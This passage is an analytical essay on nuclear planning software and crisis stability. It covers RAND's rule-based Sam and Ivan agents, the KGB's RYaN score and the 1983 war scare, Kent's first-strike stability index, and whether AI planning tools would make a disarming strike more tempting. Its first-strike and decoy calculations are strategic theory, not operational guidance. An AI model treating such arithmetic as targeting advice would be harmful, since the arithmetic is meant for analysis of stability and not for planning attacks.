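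Suppose an Ivan has attacked in Europe with conventional forces and the advance has stalled. The leadership model compares the state of the war with Ivan's aims and the risks he is willing to take. A cautious Ivan might look for a ceasefire, while a bolder one might authorise a few nuclear strikes and switch to a war plan that includes them. The combat model calculates the results, and Sam then responds according to his own rules. If Sam's response destroys something that Ivan's rules classify as vital, Ivan may escalate again, even though nobody programmed Sam to provoke him. This kind of simulation can therefore represent inadvertent escalation, but only across thresholds that a modeller thought to include.

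Davis (1989) explained in *Some Lessons Learned from Building Red Agents* that the simulated opponents, or Ivans, could have different mindsets and follow different military strategies. This was probably the system's most useful feature. If a NATO plan deterred one Ivan and provoked another, the analyst learned that its success depended on an assumption about Soviet leaders that nobody in the West could check. One of Davis's examples was an assessment of flexible response, NATO's policy of meeting an attack at whatever level seemed necessary, including by using nuclear weapons first. The system's other main use was net assessment, the comparison of the two alliances' strength that the Pentagon sponsor wanted.

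Andrew Keith examined the system in a 2025 thesis for the US Air Force's School of Advanced Air and Space Studies, *Alignment: National Security Objectives in Cold War Computer Simulations*. According to Air University's *Modernizing Nuclear Wargaming, Simulation Realism, and the Lessons Learned Pipeline*, Keith found that the agents' rules had become too opaque for government users and military staff to interpret or control. They eventually stopped using the system to help make decisions.

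This is almost the opposite of what Levin and Builder had hoped for. The rules were all explicitly written down, but a reader can understand each one and still not see what hundreds of them will do together. The problem also bears on the question in Keith's title, because staff who can't follow how the rules work together can't tell whether a simulated president is pursuing the real president's objectives.

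### The KGB's score

RYaN comes from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Some documents call it VRYAN, which adds the word for "surprise". The fullest American account of the computer model is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB), which reviewed the work of American intelligence agencies. The US government declassified the report in 2015. The report drew partly on Oleg Gordievsky, a senior KGB officer in London who had defected to Britain, and it qualified many of the details with the word "reportedly".

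According to PFIAB, the KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979. KGB officials had told the Politburo, the committee that ran the Soviet Union, that they could not assess the balance between the superpowers without one. The database held 40,000 weighted items reflecting the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force and currency reserves.

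The model fixed the combined power of the United States at 100 and expressed Soviet power on the same scale.

| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The score the model had reached by 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold |

The Politburo reportedly received results once a month. Some KGB officers had expected technological progress to improve the Soviet position, but the score fell. If it went below 40, the KGB and the military were to tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. PFIAB also recorded a claim that the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks of the score falling below 40, although the surrounding text is redacted. If that was true, a computer's output would have been a trigger for nuclear war. But PFIAB found no evidence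 that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the scores, and apparently nobody had tied the model to military operational plans. The board considered the model's influence on the Politburo unclear.

The score was a seriously flawed measure of danger because it reflected overall strength, while first-strike stability depends on what would survive an attack. If a country's score was 50 and its rival's total strength grew by 10 per cent while its own stayed the same, the score would drop to about 45, even if all of the growth came from farms and factories and neither side could destroy one more missile than before. A much poorer country with well-hidden submarines could be safe with a score of 20. The KGB's premise was that overall superiority would tempt the United States to attack, and the model could not test that premise because its builders had assumed it.

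In a separate assessment of survival, PFIAB estimated that the Soviet Union needed to deliver 6,100 warheads in a war. American simulations that approximated the Soviet model suggested that, after a massive surprise attack, the surviving Soviet forces could have delivered about a quarter of these, or roughly 1,500. A planner who must cover a target list would consider this a severe failure, but no American president could have expected the United States to survive 1,500 warheads as a functioning society. Whether the Soviet Union looked vulnerable to its leaders therefore depended on whether they judged their forces by the targets they could cover or by the damage they could still do to American society.

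PFIAB suspected that a numerical score appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers. Soviet military doctrine held that whichever side launched massed nuclear strikes first would have an overwhelming advantage, so a leader who believed the warning had a reason to fire first.

### What agents collected

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, who then ran the KGB and would lead the Soviet Union from late 1982, told a conference of officers that the new American administration was actively preparing for war. He made watching for signs of a surprise attack the top priority for KGB officers abroad, and he told a new institute inside the KGB to have the first collection requirements ready by November. Some officers in the field thought the short deadline had produced poor requirements.

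Moscow wanted to know about NATO war plans, the president's airborne command post and the work of the National Security Council. It also wanted reports on movements of gold, high-grade jewellery and rare paintings, presumably because rich people who expected a war would try to save their valuables. It told officers in London to watch banks, post offices and slaughterhouses.

The Wilson Center's collection of translated East German files, *Forecasting Nuclear War*, includes a fuller list, a KGB catalogue of 292 indicators that the Center dates to 26 November 1984. A list that long will produce false alarms. If each indicator had a 5 per cent chance of appearing in a given fortnight for innocent reasons, about 15 would appear in an average fortnight.

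The KGB knew about this problem. In August 1984 a KGB general named Shapkin warned that the sheer number of Western measures could mislead the analysts, according to a note by the Stasi, the East German security service (Stasi 1984). He wanted to keep only the indicators indispensable to a surprise attack. He also noted that about a third of the enemy's nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so a real attack might not set off everything on the list. The list could therefore produce alarms in peacetime and still miss an attack.

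Officers' reporting made this worse. From February 1983 Moscow required a report every two weeks, even if there was nothing new. The rule was sensible, because an analyst needs to know when nothing has happened, but the London office often failed to send its reports. The reports it did send were selective and lacked sources or context. In March 1984 it forwarded a British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". It also reported a local campaign for blood donors, because blood drives were on the list, and Moscow singled out that report for praise.

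None of the London officers who worked on these reports believed an attack was imminent. Two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken, but they went on sending whatever matched the requirements. PFIAB described a cycle in which worried leaders demanded more reports, which then worried them more. The software did not create this cycle, which could have happened with paper files. But once such a report was in the database, nobody reading a monthly score could tell that part of it came from a newspaper.

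### The war scare of 1983

By the autumn of 1983 relations between the superpowers were at their worst in about 20 years. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner in September, and NATO was about to deploy American Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Soviet officials feared that the missiles could hit command posts near Moscow with almost no warning, although their range was too short to reach the city. From 7 to 11 November NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the release of nuclear weapons. In that year's script, forces moved from normal readiness through several alert stages to general alert.

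PFIAB found that Soviet forces reacted in ways American intelligence had previously seen only in real crises. Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would use them, and from 4 to 10 November the air force suspended all flights except intelligence missions. PFIAB had little doubt that the exercise genuinely worried the Soviet side, but found the depth of that concern hard to judge. American intelligence had seen no sign of the large-scale mobilisation it expected before a Soviet attack on NATO.

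The National Security Archive (2015), a Washington research group that fought for 12 years to have the report released, regards it as evidence that the war scare was real. CIA's *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997), by Benjamin Fischer, reached the same conclusion from earlier sources. Fischer traced the first, largely concealed phase of the scare to early 1981, when the KGB used its computer program to prepare an estimate. In an article for a CIA journal, he argued that Soviet leaders wanted RYaN data more for a pre-emptive attack on the new American missile sites than for retaliation.

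Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, disputes almost all of this. Using archives from former Warsaw Pact countries, he argues that Soviet leaders never thought Able Archer was cover for an attack and never considered striking first. He describes RYaN in 1983 as little more than a new research project. He also quotes a private conversation from July 1981, only two months after Andropov's alarming speech to the KGB, in which Andropov said that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. Miles notes that other scholars also doubt that the world came close to disaster, including Mark Kramer, Gordon Barrass, Raymond Garthoff, Beatrice Heuser and Vojtech Mastny.

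The Stasi note supports Miles on RYaN. The KGB had not set up a division to run the warning effort until July 1984, eight months after Able Archer, and was still revising both the list of indicators and the division's structure. When Shapkin looked at the Stasi's computer projects, he said Soviet experience showed that such projects could fail if their builders left basic problems of logic and software unsolved. His comment suggests that the KGB did not have a reliable computer warning system itself.

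But the two sides are partly arguing about different things. PFIAB's account of a scoring model in use from 1979 can be true even if the system for monitoring indicators was still unfinished in 1984. Soviet commanders could have ordered the air alert without RYaN, because they saw an unusual exercise at a bad time. The National Security Archive argues that Soviet leaders were afraid and also used the fear as propaganda, which would also fit Andropov's inconsistent remarks.

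The claim that the computer score drove the scare is the weakest part of the story, and PFIAB's own chronology is evidence against it. The urgency of RYaN reporting was fading by the middle of 1984, and by early 1985 KGB officers no longer took the threat of a surprise attack seriously. But the score had fallen to 45 by 1984, only five points above the critical threshold. If the score had determined how afraid the leaders were, their fear should have been greatest when it was in fact easing. PFIAB's explanations for the change include the absence of the expected attack, the cost of matching the American build-up, and the departure of some of the most suspicious leaders.

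### Many scenarios and a single score

With Sam and Ivan, an analyst could examine a set of possible wars and change the assumptions behind each one. The KGB gave the Politburo one figure a month, which did not show how the result would change if some of the 40,000 weights were wrong. RAND's users were studying policies and had time to doubt what they saw. Soviet leaders, by contrast, would have had at most ten minutes to choose a response after confirmation of incoming missiles, according to a PFIAB estimate. They would have made that choice with whatever beliefs about American intentions they had already formed from months of reports.

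Both systems were hard for their users to inspect, and how users responded seems to have depended on the institution. American staff who could not interpret the rules stopped using the system. KGB officers in London who doubted the requirements kept supplying data because headquarters demanded it and praised them for it. This is a reason to ask whether the users of any planning tool can safely say that it is wrong. However, this is only one comparison, and dissent had very different consequences in the two countries.

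American intelligence made a mistake similar to the KGB's, but without using a model. Two special estimates in 1984 stated that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict. PFIAB criticised the analysts for defending a single strong conclusion. It recommended that they set out each major interpretation and estimate how likely it was and how serious the consequences of wrongly rejecting it would be. In a hypothetical case, an analyst might see only a 10 per cent chance that Soviet leaders really feared an attack. That interpretation could still deserve the most attention, because holding an alert or exercise without considering it might start a war.

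RAND's alternative Ivans suited this kind of reasoning. But someone would have had to write an Ivan that mistook an exercise for an attack, and the official American view in 1984 was that there was no such Soviet leader. The officers in charge of Able Archer had no guidance on this possibility. When they saw parts of the Soviet forces move to an unusual level of alert, their instinct was not to respond, and PFIAB thought this had reduced the danger.

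Today's tools differ from both systems, which makes it difficult to draw direct lessons. People chose the rules and weights of the 1980s systems, and someone with enough patience could have read them. A language model that drafts military options has no list of rules to read, so the opacity that Keith described could be worse. But a staff can quickly and easily ask it for ten different interpretations of an opponent, whereas RAND's modellers had to build each one. Experiments are needed to find out whether those interpretations would differ in useful ways or be ten versions of the same answer.

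We can't tell from these two cases how often planning software makes a crisis more dangerous. Both come from a single rivalry, and no nuclear war ever tested Ivan's behaviour or the KGB's threshold of 40. Current sensor and targeting systems also produce results far more often than once a month. The London officers had time to joke, complain and miss deadlines, and their failure to send reports may have kept some bad data from reaching Moscow.

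RAND says its new escalation model, ROMANCER, was inspired by the older system. ROMANCER contains much less military detail and focuses on how the people in a nuclear crisis think and feel. Analysts can use it to test assumptions about decisions and compare the risks of different courses of action, but RAND says it is not designed to predict what a particular leader will do.

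## Theoretical arguments on whether planning tools make a first strike more tempting

Historical evidence is scarce, so most of the debate rests on theory, which predates the current tools. The theory concerns what sensible leaders would do if they feared an attack and had some estimate, right or wrong, of what striking first would achieve.

### Reciprocal fear

Fear of an attack can also build on itself. If one government fears an attack a little, its rival may worry that it will strike out of fear, and the first government can work that out too. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined the idea that a small initial probability of attack grows through a "multiplier" as each side adds the other's fear to its own.

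Suppose each side starts with a 5 per cent chance of attacking for reasons of its own, and each percentage point of risk it sees that the other will attack adds half a point to that chance. The 5 per cent on one side adds 2.5 points on the other, which adds another 1.25 on the first, and so on until both settle at 10 per cent. If each point added 0.8 of a point instead, both would settle at 25 per cent.

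It is not obvious that sensible leaders would let mutual fear push them into a first strike. Schelling tried to find out whether an explicit model could produce this outcome between two rational players who both understood their predicament. A leader who sees a 10 per cent risk of attack has no good reason to start a nuclear war because of it, and a rival who knows this has no reason to become more afraid. For fear to compound, each side must be unsure how nervous the other is, or how much the other thinks it could gain by going first. A secret planning tool adds to that doubt even if nobody uses it to plan an attack.

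### The first-strike stability index

At RAND in the 1980s, Glenn Kent, the Air Force general who had helped create the SIOP, tried to quantify the temptation to strike first. American analysts usually judged deterrence by comparing what the Soviet Union would lose by attacking with what it would lose by doing nothing. They assumed it would lose nothing by doing nothing, so deterrence always looked strong. Kent wrote in his RAND memoir that this troubled him because it ignored the possibility that Soviet leaders might expect an American attack. He quoted Schelling on "the fear of being a poor second for not going first". Kent thought that in a crisis, leaders on both sides would compare striking first with waiting and perhaps being struck first.

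Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, made this comparison for the American and Soviet arsenals. RAND's *First-Strike Stability*, which Kent and Thaler published a year later, turned it into an index. The calculation starts with both sides' weapons and how exposed they are. The attacker fires at the other side's weapons, beginning where each shot destroys the most, and keeps the rest of its force for other targets. The victim retaliates with whatever survives. A curve then converts the weapons each side has left into the percentage of the other's "value" that they would damage, meaning such things as population and industry. The cost of the war to side A is

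$$C_A = D_A + 0.3\,(1 - D_B)$$

Here $D_A$ is the share of A's value that the war destroys and $D_B$ is the share of B's. The second term counts the damage that A failed to inflict. Kent multiplied it by 0.3 because he assumed that each side cares more about its own losses, but the method works with any weight. The lowest possible cost is zero, which is also the cost of peace, so this formula, unlike the Arsenal Exchange Model's objective, can't rank a war above peace.

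The index multiplies one ratio for each side, the cost of striking first divided by the cost of striking second:

$$\text{Index} = \frac{C_{A,\,\text{first}}}{C_{A,\,\text{second}}} \times \frac{C_{B,\,\text{first}}}{C_{B,\,\text{second}}}$$

It equals 1 if neither side saves anything by going first, and 0 if either side could go first at no cost. The Stability Index that Strategic Command later used in Sun City was based on much the same comparison.

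In a simple model of two equal sides, the side that strikes first loses 50 per cent of its value and destroys 65 per cent of the other's. Each side's score is the percentage of its own value that it loses plus 0.3 times the percentage of the other's that survives, so a higher score is worse. Striking first scores 50 + 0.3 × 35, or about 60, and striking second scores 65 + 0.3 × 50, or 80. If side A acquires a planning tool that finds a better attack on side B's weapons, so that B's retaliation destroys 35 per cent of A instead of 50, A's score for striking first falls to about 45. B's score for striking second rises to about 85 because B inflicts less damage, although its own losses are unchanged.

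| | Without the tool | After A acquires it |
|---|---|---|
| A strikes first: cost to A | 60 | 45 |
| A strikes first: cost to B | 80 | 85 |
| B strikes first: cost to B | 60 | 60 |
| B strikes first: cost to A | 80 | 80 |
| First-strike stability index | 0.56 | 0.40 |

Kent took the expected cost of waiting to be the cost of going second multiplied by the probability that the other side attacks. A leader who only wants the lowest expected cost should therefore strike once that probability is higher than the ratio. The tool lowers this threshold from 75 to 56 per cent for A's leader. B's threshold falls only from 75 to 71 per cent, but B now faces a rival that would strike when less sure of being attacked.

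Even 56 per cent is a high threshold. If A's leader puts the risk of attack at 20 per cent, the tool changes nothing unless it cuts A's cost of striking first to 16. At the other extreme, Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, suggested that leaders might strike first more from desperation and fatalism than from calculation. A leader who is certain that war is coming would prefer the cost of striking first, 60, to the cost of being struck first, 80, even without the tool. In this model, the tool matters to leaders who think war probable but not certain.

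Kent used the index to compare forces, not to measure how stable a balance was in absolute terms. He also separated first-strike instability, which comes from the weapons, from crisis instability, which can come from stress, ambiguous information or a misreading of the enemy's intentions, and which he didn't think anyone could quantify. A planning tool can affect both, because it may change what the weapons would achieve and what leaders are told they would achieve. Because the index multiplies two ratios, a value of 0.5 can mean that both sides face a moderate temptation, or that one faces a strong temptation and the other none, so anyone using the index should look at the two ratios as well.

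### Ten ways a tool could matter

The arguments for and against planning tools mostly concern the same few effects.

| What the tool affects | A first strike becomes more tempting if | It becomes less tempting if |
|---|---|---|
| Expected results | Planners find an attack that leaves fewer weapons to retaliate | Leaders see that every attack would fail |
| Time | Both sides revise plans faster and leaders have less time to decide | Staff finish sooner and leaders have longer to think |
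| Secrecy and self-knowledge | Rivals can't see or count the software and assume the worst | A state checks its own forces and trusts its ability to retaliate |
| Errors | Leaders trust a result that is wrong | The software catches planning mistakes |
| Smaller attacks | A conventional plan hits nuclear forces by accident | Leaders have better limited options |

### Expected results of a first strike

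The example with costs of 45 and 85 assumed a large improvement, but real improvements may be much smaller. Their effect also depends on how many weapons the rival would have left. Kent's damage curves rise steeply and then flatten, because the first few weapons hit the most valuable targets. He estimated that 2,000 weapons could damage about 80 per cent of American value. Cutting the retaliation from 4,000 weapons to 3,000 would therefore spare the attacker very little damage, and better allocation alone may not achieve even that cut. Reducing a rival's surviving warheads from 20 to five, however, could change a leader's calculation. How many warheads better planning could remove depends on the forces involved.

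Missile defence can make a small improvement in strike planning matter more. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, concluded that if either superpower deployed nationwide missile defences in competition with the other's offensive weapons, first-strike stability would generally fall. A defence that is too weak to stop a full attack may still stop a weakened retaliation. Suppose a defence can intercept 300 warheads. If the enemy fires 1,000, 700 get through. If a first strike leaves the enemy with 350, only 50 get through, and if better planning reduces that force to 290, none do. Without the defence, the same planning gain would only reduce the retaliation from 350 warheads to 290.

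In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (*Texas National Security Review*), Horowitz (2026) doubts that software could find and destroy mobile forces reliably enough for a disarming attack. An attacker who locates a missile truck still has to pass on the location and launch a weapon, and the truck may move before the weapon arrives, since better planning doesn't shorten the flight. A disarming attack would have to hit every truck at once, against an opponent trying to hide them. But Horowitz says the risk would grow if AI and related technologies advanced faster than most experts assume, and a tool could be dangerous sooner if it merely convinced a leader that the attack would work.

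Software can test many more attack plans than a staff could, so if every plan fails, that is stronger evidence that a first strike would fail than the failure of a single plan. But leaders have to see that result and accept it. Kent once briefed a senior official of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme, on the levels of defence at which first-strike stability would be lowest. The official put his finger near the least stable part of the chart and said, "This is where we want to be." If a staff learns that 12 enemy warheads would survive, it may also ask for the weapons to destroy them. The finding would make a first strike less tempting now, but the request would give the rival a reason to build more weapons.

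### Time to decide

If both sides can revise their plans in minutes, each has less time to understand what the other is doing. Horowitz worries that AI could speed up conventional war so much that leaders fear losing before they can make a considered decision about nuclear weapons. They might respond by preparing to launch on warning or by authorizing lower commanders in advance to fire. Either step would reduce the damage they expect from waiting but make a false alarm more likely to start a war. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, raises a different problem. Deterrence includes a promise not to punish a rival who holds back, and the rival may doubt that promise if the punishment could come too quickly for anyone to halt it.

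Faster staff work could also give leaders more time. If a staff needs ten minutes to prepare options during an attack and a program needs one, the leader could gain nine minutes. Horowitz similarly argues that faster early warning of a launch could relieve the pressure for a hasty decision. But the staff may use the saved time to produce more options instead of giving it to the leader. A state that plans faster also needs less time to prepare an attack, which may give its opponent less warning.

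Leaders have more time to decide whether to launch if their weapons can survive an attack. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, a 1960 magazine article, Schelling wanted strategic forces that would not have to be launched as soon as a warning came. A state with missiles on hidden submarines can wait to find out whether an alarm is false, however fast a rival's planners work.

Kent found that sending submarines to sea and moving missile trucks out of their garrisons raised the stability index, although most people thought that such alerts brought war closer. A planning tool that used his index would therefore recommend dispersing forces early in a crisis. But the rival can't see the reason for the move. American officers who watched Soviet forces raise their alert during Able Archer chose not to respond, but another staff might have taken the same movements for preparations to attack. Kent preferred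 forces that were always hard to destroy, partly because protecting them takes no special order in a crisis.

### Software that rivals cannot count

Satellites can photograph missile silos but not the software that allocates weapons to targets. Lonergan argues that AI is especially hard to assess because even the engineers who build a generative model struggle to explain why it produced a particular output, and because companies keep their models and training data to themselves. A government that demonstrated its software to reassure a rival would also show that rival how to defeat it.

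Governments have never been able to inspect each other's war plans, codebreaking or methods of finding submarines, so planning software adds to an existing kind of doubt. The effect on stability depends on how a rival that assumes the worst reacts. If it buys more mobile missile launchers and submarines, a first strike against it becomes less attractive. Kent and colleagues found that the types and posture of weapons mattered more for first-strike stability than their numbers, and that cutting numbers alone could make it worse. Kent's memoir adds that some cheating on arms control treaties could be stabilising, a finding his team chose not to emphasise because it was so awkward. If each side knew that the other had extra missiles but didn't know where they were, neither could target them.

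A government that instead adopts launch on warning makes accidental war more likely. A poor government may be more likely to choose this, since changing a procedure costs much less than building submarines. Even the safer reaction of building submarines harms arms-race stability, because the government with the planning tools will see new missiles and may not believe that its own software caused them.

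A state can also use a planning tool to simulate an attack on itself. Staff can enter their own bases, communications and alert procedures, look for the most damaging plan of attack, and fix the weaknesses it exposes. They don't need a rival's cooperation, although they do have to guess its abilities. This could give leaders justified confidence that they can retaliate, and so a reason to wait. Staff can repair a serious weakness they find in peacetime, but a leader who hears of one during a crisis has a new reason to fire before the enemy exploits it.

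### False confidence and fewer errors

The American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn argued that numbers were the only way to communicate even an intuition accurately. He admitted, in a passage that the Hudson Institute quotes, that using them "may have the unfortunate effect of giving an appearance of great certainty", so he wrote "could", "might" and "about" fairly often. An optimiser's output has no such words unless somebody adds them, and a briefer short of time may leave them out.

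Horowitz describes experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. Those with the aid missed events it had not flagged and followed wrong recommendations that contradicted their training and other, fully reliable indicators. Horowitz thinks users tend to trust a technology too much at first and too little after accidents, until knowledge and experience bring their expectations in line with what it can do. He concludes that pessimists and optimists about AI and stability could both be right, at different times.

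This account is plausible for tools that people use often, but it may not apply to planning a nuclear first strike. Users learn how far to trust a tool by comparing its predictions with what happened, and nobody has fought a nuclear war to compare with. Staff can check some predictions, such as flight times, in exercises. Experience in conventional war could mislead them, because if a program has done well against airfields, they may trust its forecasts about hidden missiles too much.

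The opposite argument is that software reduces errors. Staff can use it to catch a target assigned twice, a flight time added up wrongly or a forgotten reserve. Whether this makes war less likely depends on the plan. Removing mistakes from a plan to protect submarines, or to avoid an enemy's command posts, makes a first strike less tempting for at least one side, but removing them from a first-strike plan makes the strike more effective. Software can also make mistakes harder to notice. Kent's team did hundreds of index calculations on handheld calculators, and he believed they learned more that way than they would have by building a computer model. He was often shocked by how little insight he found among analysts who ran models such as the Arsenal Exchange Model. Kent was biased toward his own method, but people who do the arithmetic themselves usually know which number the answer depends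 on.

### Conventional plans and limited options

A conventional plan can unintentionally reduce a rival's ability to retaliate. Horowitz doesn't think a fast conventional defeat would by itself break nuclear deterrence, because nuclear states already plan for wars that go badly. But he accepts that this argument is weaker where conventional and nuclear forces share command systems, because an attack on those systems affects both. Even a small loss of the ability to retaliate makes waiting riskier, so a leader would strike at a lower level of fear.

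The risk of accidentally striking an opponent's nuclear forces depends on the number of targets struck as well as the care taken over each one. Suppose one in 1,000 targets turns out to serve those forces. A staff that strikes 50 targets a day would hit such a site about once in 20 days. If software let it strike 500 a day, it would hit one about every two days. Software can also check every target against a protected list without lapses from fatigue, and if that cut the error rate to one in 10,000, the interval would return to 20 days. A tool that multiplies the number of strikes is therefore as safe as the old method only if it cuts the error rate by the same factor. A protected list can't prevent strikes on sites whose nuclear role the planners don't know about.

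Better limited options might help a leader who would otherwise have to choose between a massive attack and doing nothing. A planner could use software to design a small strike that avoids the opponent's warning radars, leadership and retaliatory forces. The usual objection is that a leader may be more willing to use nuclear weapons if the option looks small and controlled. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on Thomas Schelling's ideas, recalls that while he was laying the foundations of stability theory, he was also working out how to use nuclear weapons to coerce an opponent, including in a memo to President John F. Kennedy during the Berlin crisis.

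Kent's index can't settle this disagreement because it measures an all-out effort to limit damage, whereas a limited strike deliberately leaves most of the opponent's weapons intact. The result of a limited strike depends on whether the opponent recognises and accepts the limit. A more precise plan makes the limit clearer to its planners, but an opponent assessing the strike with damaged sensors may not see it as limited.

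### Geist on deception

Edward Geist argues in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* that AI may help the side hiding its nuclear forces at least as much as the side searching for them. Most arguments about expected results rest on the assumption that it helps the searching side. In Lonergan's summary of Geist, AI could act as a "fog of war machine" that makes deception more effective, so that attacks on nuclear forces remain unreliable and deterrence holds.

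A hypothetical case shows how target recognition software could matter. A country has 50 missile trucks and 450 decoys, and its enemy has 100 warheads to use against them. If the enemy can't tell trucks from decoys, it destroys ten real trucks on average. With perfect recognition software, it would destroy all 50. If the defender then used its own software to make the decoys convincing again, the average would return to ten.

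Axelrod (1979) reached a related conclusion without reference to AI. He modelled when to use a secret means of surprise, such as a trick that will work only once. A rational owner may save it for the most important occasion. He concluded that as observation improves, the potential for surprise and deception may increase, and that leaders may be overconfident about predicting an opponent just when the stakes become large. An opponent that saves its best deception for a war will look easy to track until then, so a tool that has accurately tracked its movements in exercises for years may fail when war begins.

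Axelrod's warning also points to a weakness in Geist's argument. Deception discourages an attack only if the attacker suspects it. Suppose the attacker's software identifies 100 vehicles with high confidence, including what it labels as all 50 real trucks, but only ten of the 100 are real. The planner would expect a successful disarming strike, yet 40 trucks would survive to retaliate. The deception would have protected most of the trucks without deterring the attack. A defender could reduce this risk by letting its rival know that it uses many good decoys, without revealing which vehicles they are. Planners could help by testing their software against their own side's decoys and including the failures in the briefing.

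Defenders also can't be sure that their decoys still work, because a rival that had learned to see through them would keep quiet about it. This uncertainty may make a government that relies on hiding its weapons nervous, especially if it has few of them.

### Confidence in a second strike

Horowitz argues that the effect of AI depends mainly on how confident nuclear states are in their second strike. A state that trusts its forces to survive has little reason to take risks with AI to gain speed or endurance, while one that fears being disarmed may accept unreliable automation as the better option. He suggests that this may be one reason senior American officials have sounded unenthusiastic about using AI in core nuclear functions, and that vulnerable states such as North Korea or Pakistan might be more tempted. He presents this as a theory for others to test, since there is not yet evidence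 to decide between the competing claims.

The idea fits the break-even calculation. If a country would suffer almost as much by striking first as by striking second, its ratio is close to 1 and its leaders have little reason to hurry. The idea also helps explain why the same software could have opposite effects in two countries.

Russia has a large nuclear arsenal, yet it has said it is developing a nuclear-armed uncrewed underwater vehicle, an exception Horowitz calls "admittedly a large caveat". He suggests that Russia relies more on nuclear weapons because it considers its conventional forces weaker than those of the United States. That may be right, but it means that confidence in a second strike isn't the only factor.

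Horowitz's argument also concerns the risks a state takes with its own systems, but a planning tool can affect the other side too. A country that trusts its submarines may feel free to build excellent software to find and attack a rival's missiles, and the rival may respond with the dangerous automation he describes. The confident country would have taken no risk with its own nuclear command, but it would still have made its rival more dangerous. Predictions therefore need to account for both sides' confidence and how each side's tools affect the other's confidence.

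### Proving restraint to a rival

Arms controllers have looked for ways to reassure a frightened opponent since the late 1950s. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, Schelling (1960) attributed much of the then-recent change in thinking about arms control to new attention to safeguards against surprise attack. Horowitz proposes several modern equivalents, which he calls confidence-building measures. States could exchange information about military systems that use AI, or promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launch. They could also sign an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which he says reduced the risk of accidental conflict, "albeit mildly". Sixty countries have endorsed a political declaration on responsible military use of AI.

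These measures suit autonomous vehicles and launch systems better than planning software. An incident agreement helps when a drone collides with a ship, but a planning tool is used inside a headquarters and causes no visible incidents. A promise of human control over launch does not limit which software planners can use. Lonergan also notes that the United States and China have struggled to agree on what human control of AI-enabled weapons means.

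A government could try to show that its program contains a rule against targeting a rival's nuclear forces. Inspectors would have to believe that the program they saw was the one in use and that nobody would delete the rule after they left. An inspection might also reveal how the software works, and Horowitz expects governments to resist measures that expose their capabilities or help a rival improve its own. It would also be hard to separate military from civilian software, because the same mathematics matches weapons to targets and lorries to deliveries. Horowitz thinks the easiest measures would share ways to make systems safer without making them more capable, as with the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, but he says it is still unclear how this would work technically.

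Governments could instead show restraint in ways that others can see. *Stability* (1958), a declassified paper on inspection schemes, proposed judging them with a mathematical model of a surprise attack and the retaliation to it. A government could apply the same test to its planning software by assuming that the tool worked perfectly and estimating how many of a rival's weapons would survive an attack. If enough would survive to deter the government, the rival would have less reason to care what the software could do. If not, the government could give up some of the weapons that threaten the rival's forces, or stop objecting when the rival hides and disperses those forces.

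Schelling saw that restraint benefits the side that shows it, because an enemy whose forces are plainly invulnerable has less reason to strike first out of fear. But this idea has met resistance. In the mid-1980s an American government working group criticised an arms control proposal by Kent because it "allowed, and even encouraged" Soviet measures to make their forces less vulnerable. The group removed the statement only after vigorous protest. Kent also recognised that first-strike stability conflicts with limiting damage to one's own country if war comes, and with persuading the Soviet Union that an attack on America's allies could escalate out of control. A government that wants to be able to do either has a reason to develop the planning tools that its rival fears.

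## Calculations of a disarming first strike and what better planning adds

A country has good reason to fear a rival's planning software if the software could help the rival destroy all the country's nuclear weapons before it can fire them. Strategists call this a disarming first strike, and several calculations of whether one would work are public. Analysts combine much the same numbers: how many weapons the victim has, how many of those the attacker can locate, and how likely each shot is to succeed. They still reach opposite conclusions, partly because they disagree about one or two of the numbers and partly because they disagree about how many surviving weapons an attacker could accept.

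### Estimates for the United States and Russia

Lieber and Press (2016), two American political scientists, think that a disarming strike by either superpower had become impossible by the mid-1960s, because each side had too many weapons on too many kinds of launcher and missiles weren't accurate enough to destroy them all. Analysts still went on calculating the results of nuclear attacks. Leitenberg (1985), in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, surveyed more than 40 models of an exchange between American and Soviet forces and found that their estimates of how well an attack on missile silos would do varied enormously.

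Leitenberg traced much of the variation in estimates to assumptions nobody could test. No country had ever launched hundreds of missiles at once, so analysts had to guess how reliable and accurate the missiles would be in a mass attack. They also had to guess whether the victim would fire its own missiles before the attacker's arrived, in which case many warheads would hit empty silos. He thought most published estimates greatly exaggerated how many American missiles a Soviet attack would destroy, because the analysts had simplified too much. He considered the results of an American attack just as uncertain.

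The question came back when Russia let much of the Soviet arsenal decay. In *The End of MAD?*, Lieber and Press (2006) used a simple exchange model to argue that the United States was close to "nuclear primacy", the ability to destroy the long-range nuclear forces of Russia or China in a first strike. MAD, or mutual assured destruction, is the condition in which each side can destroy the other even after absorbing an attack. Lieber and Press pointed to steady improvements in American weapons, a sharp decline in Russian ones and very slow modernisation in China. *Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006), a commentary on a website about Russian forces, stressed that they were claiming an American attack could destroy every Russian strategic launcher.

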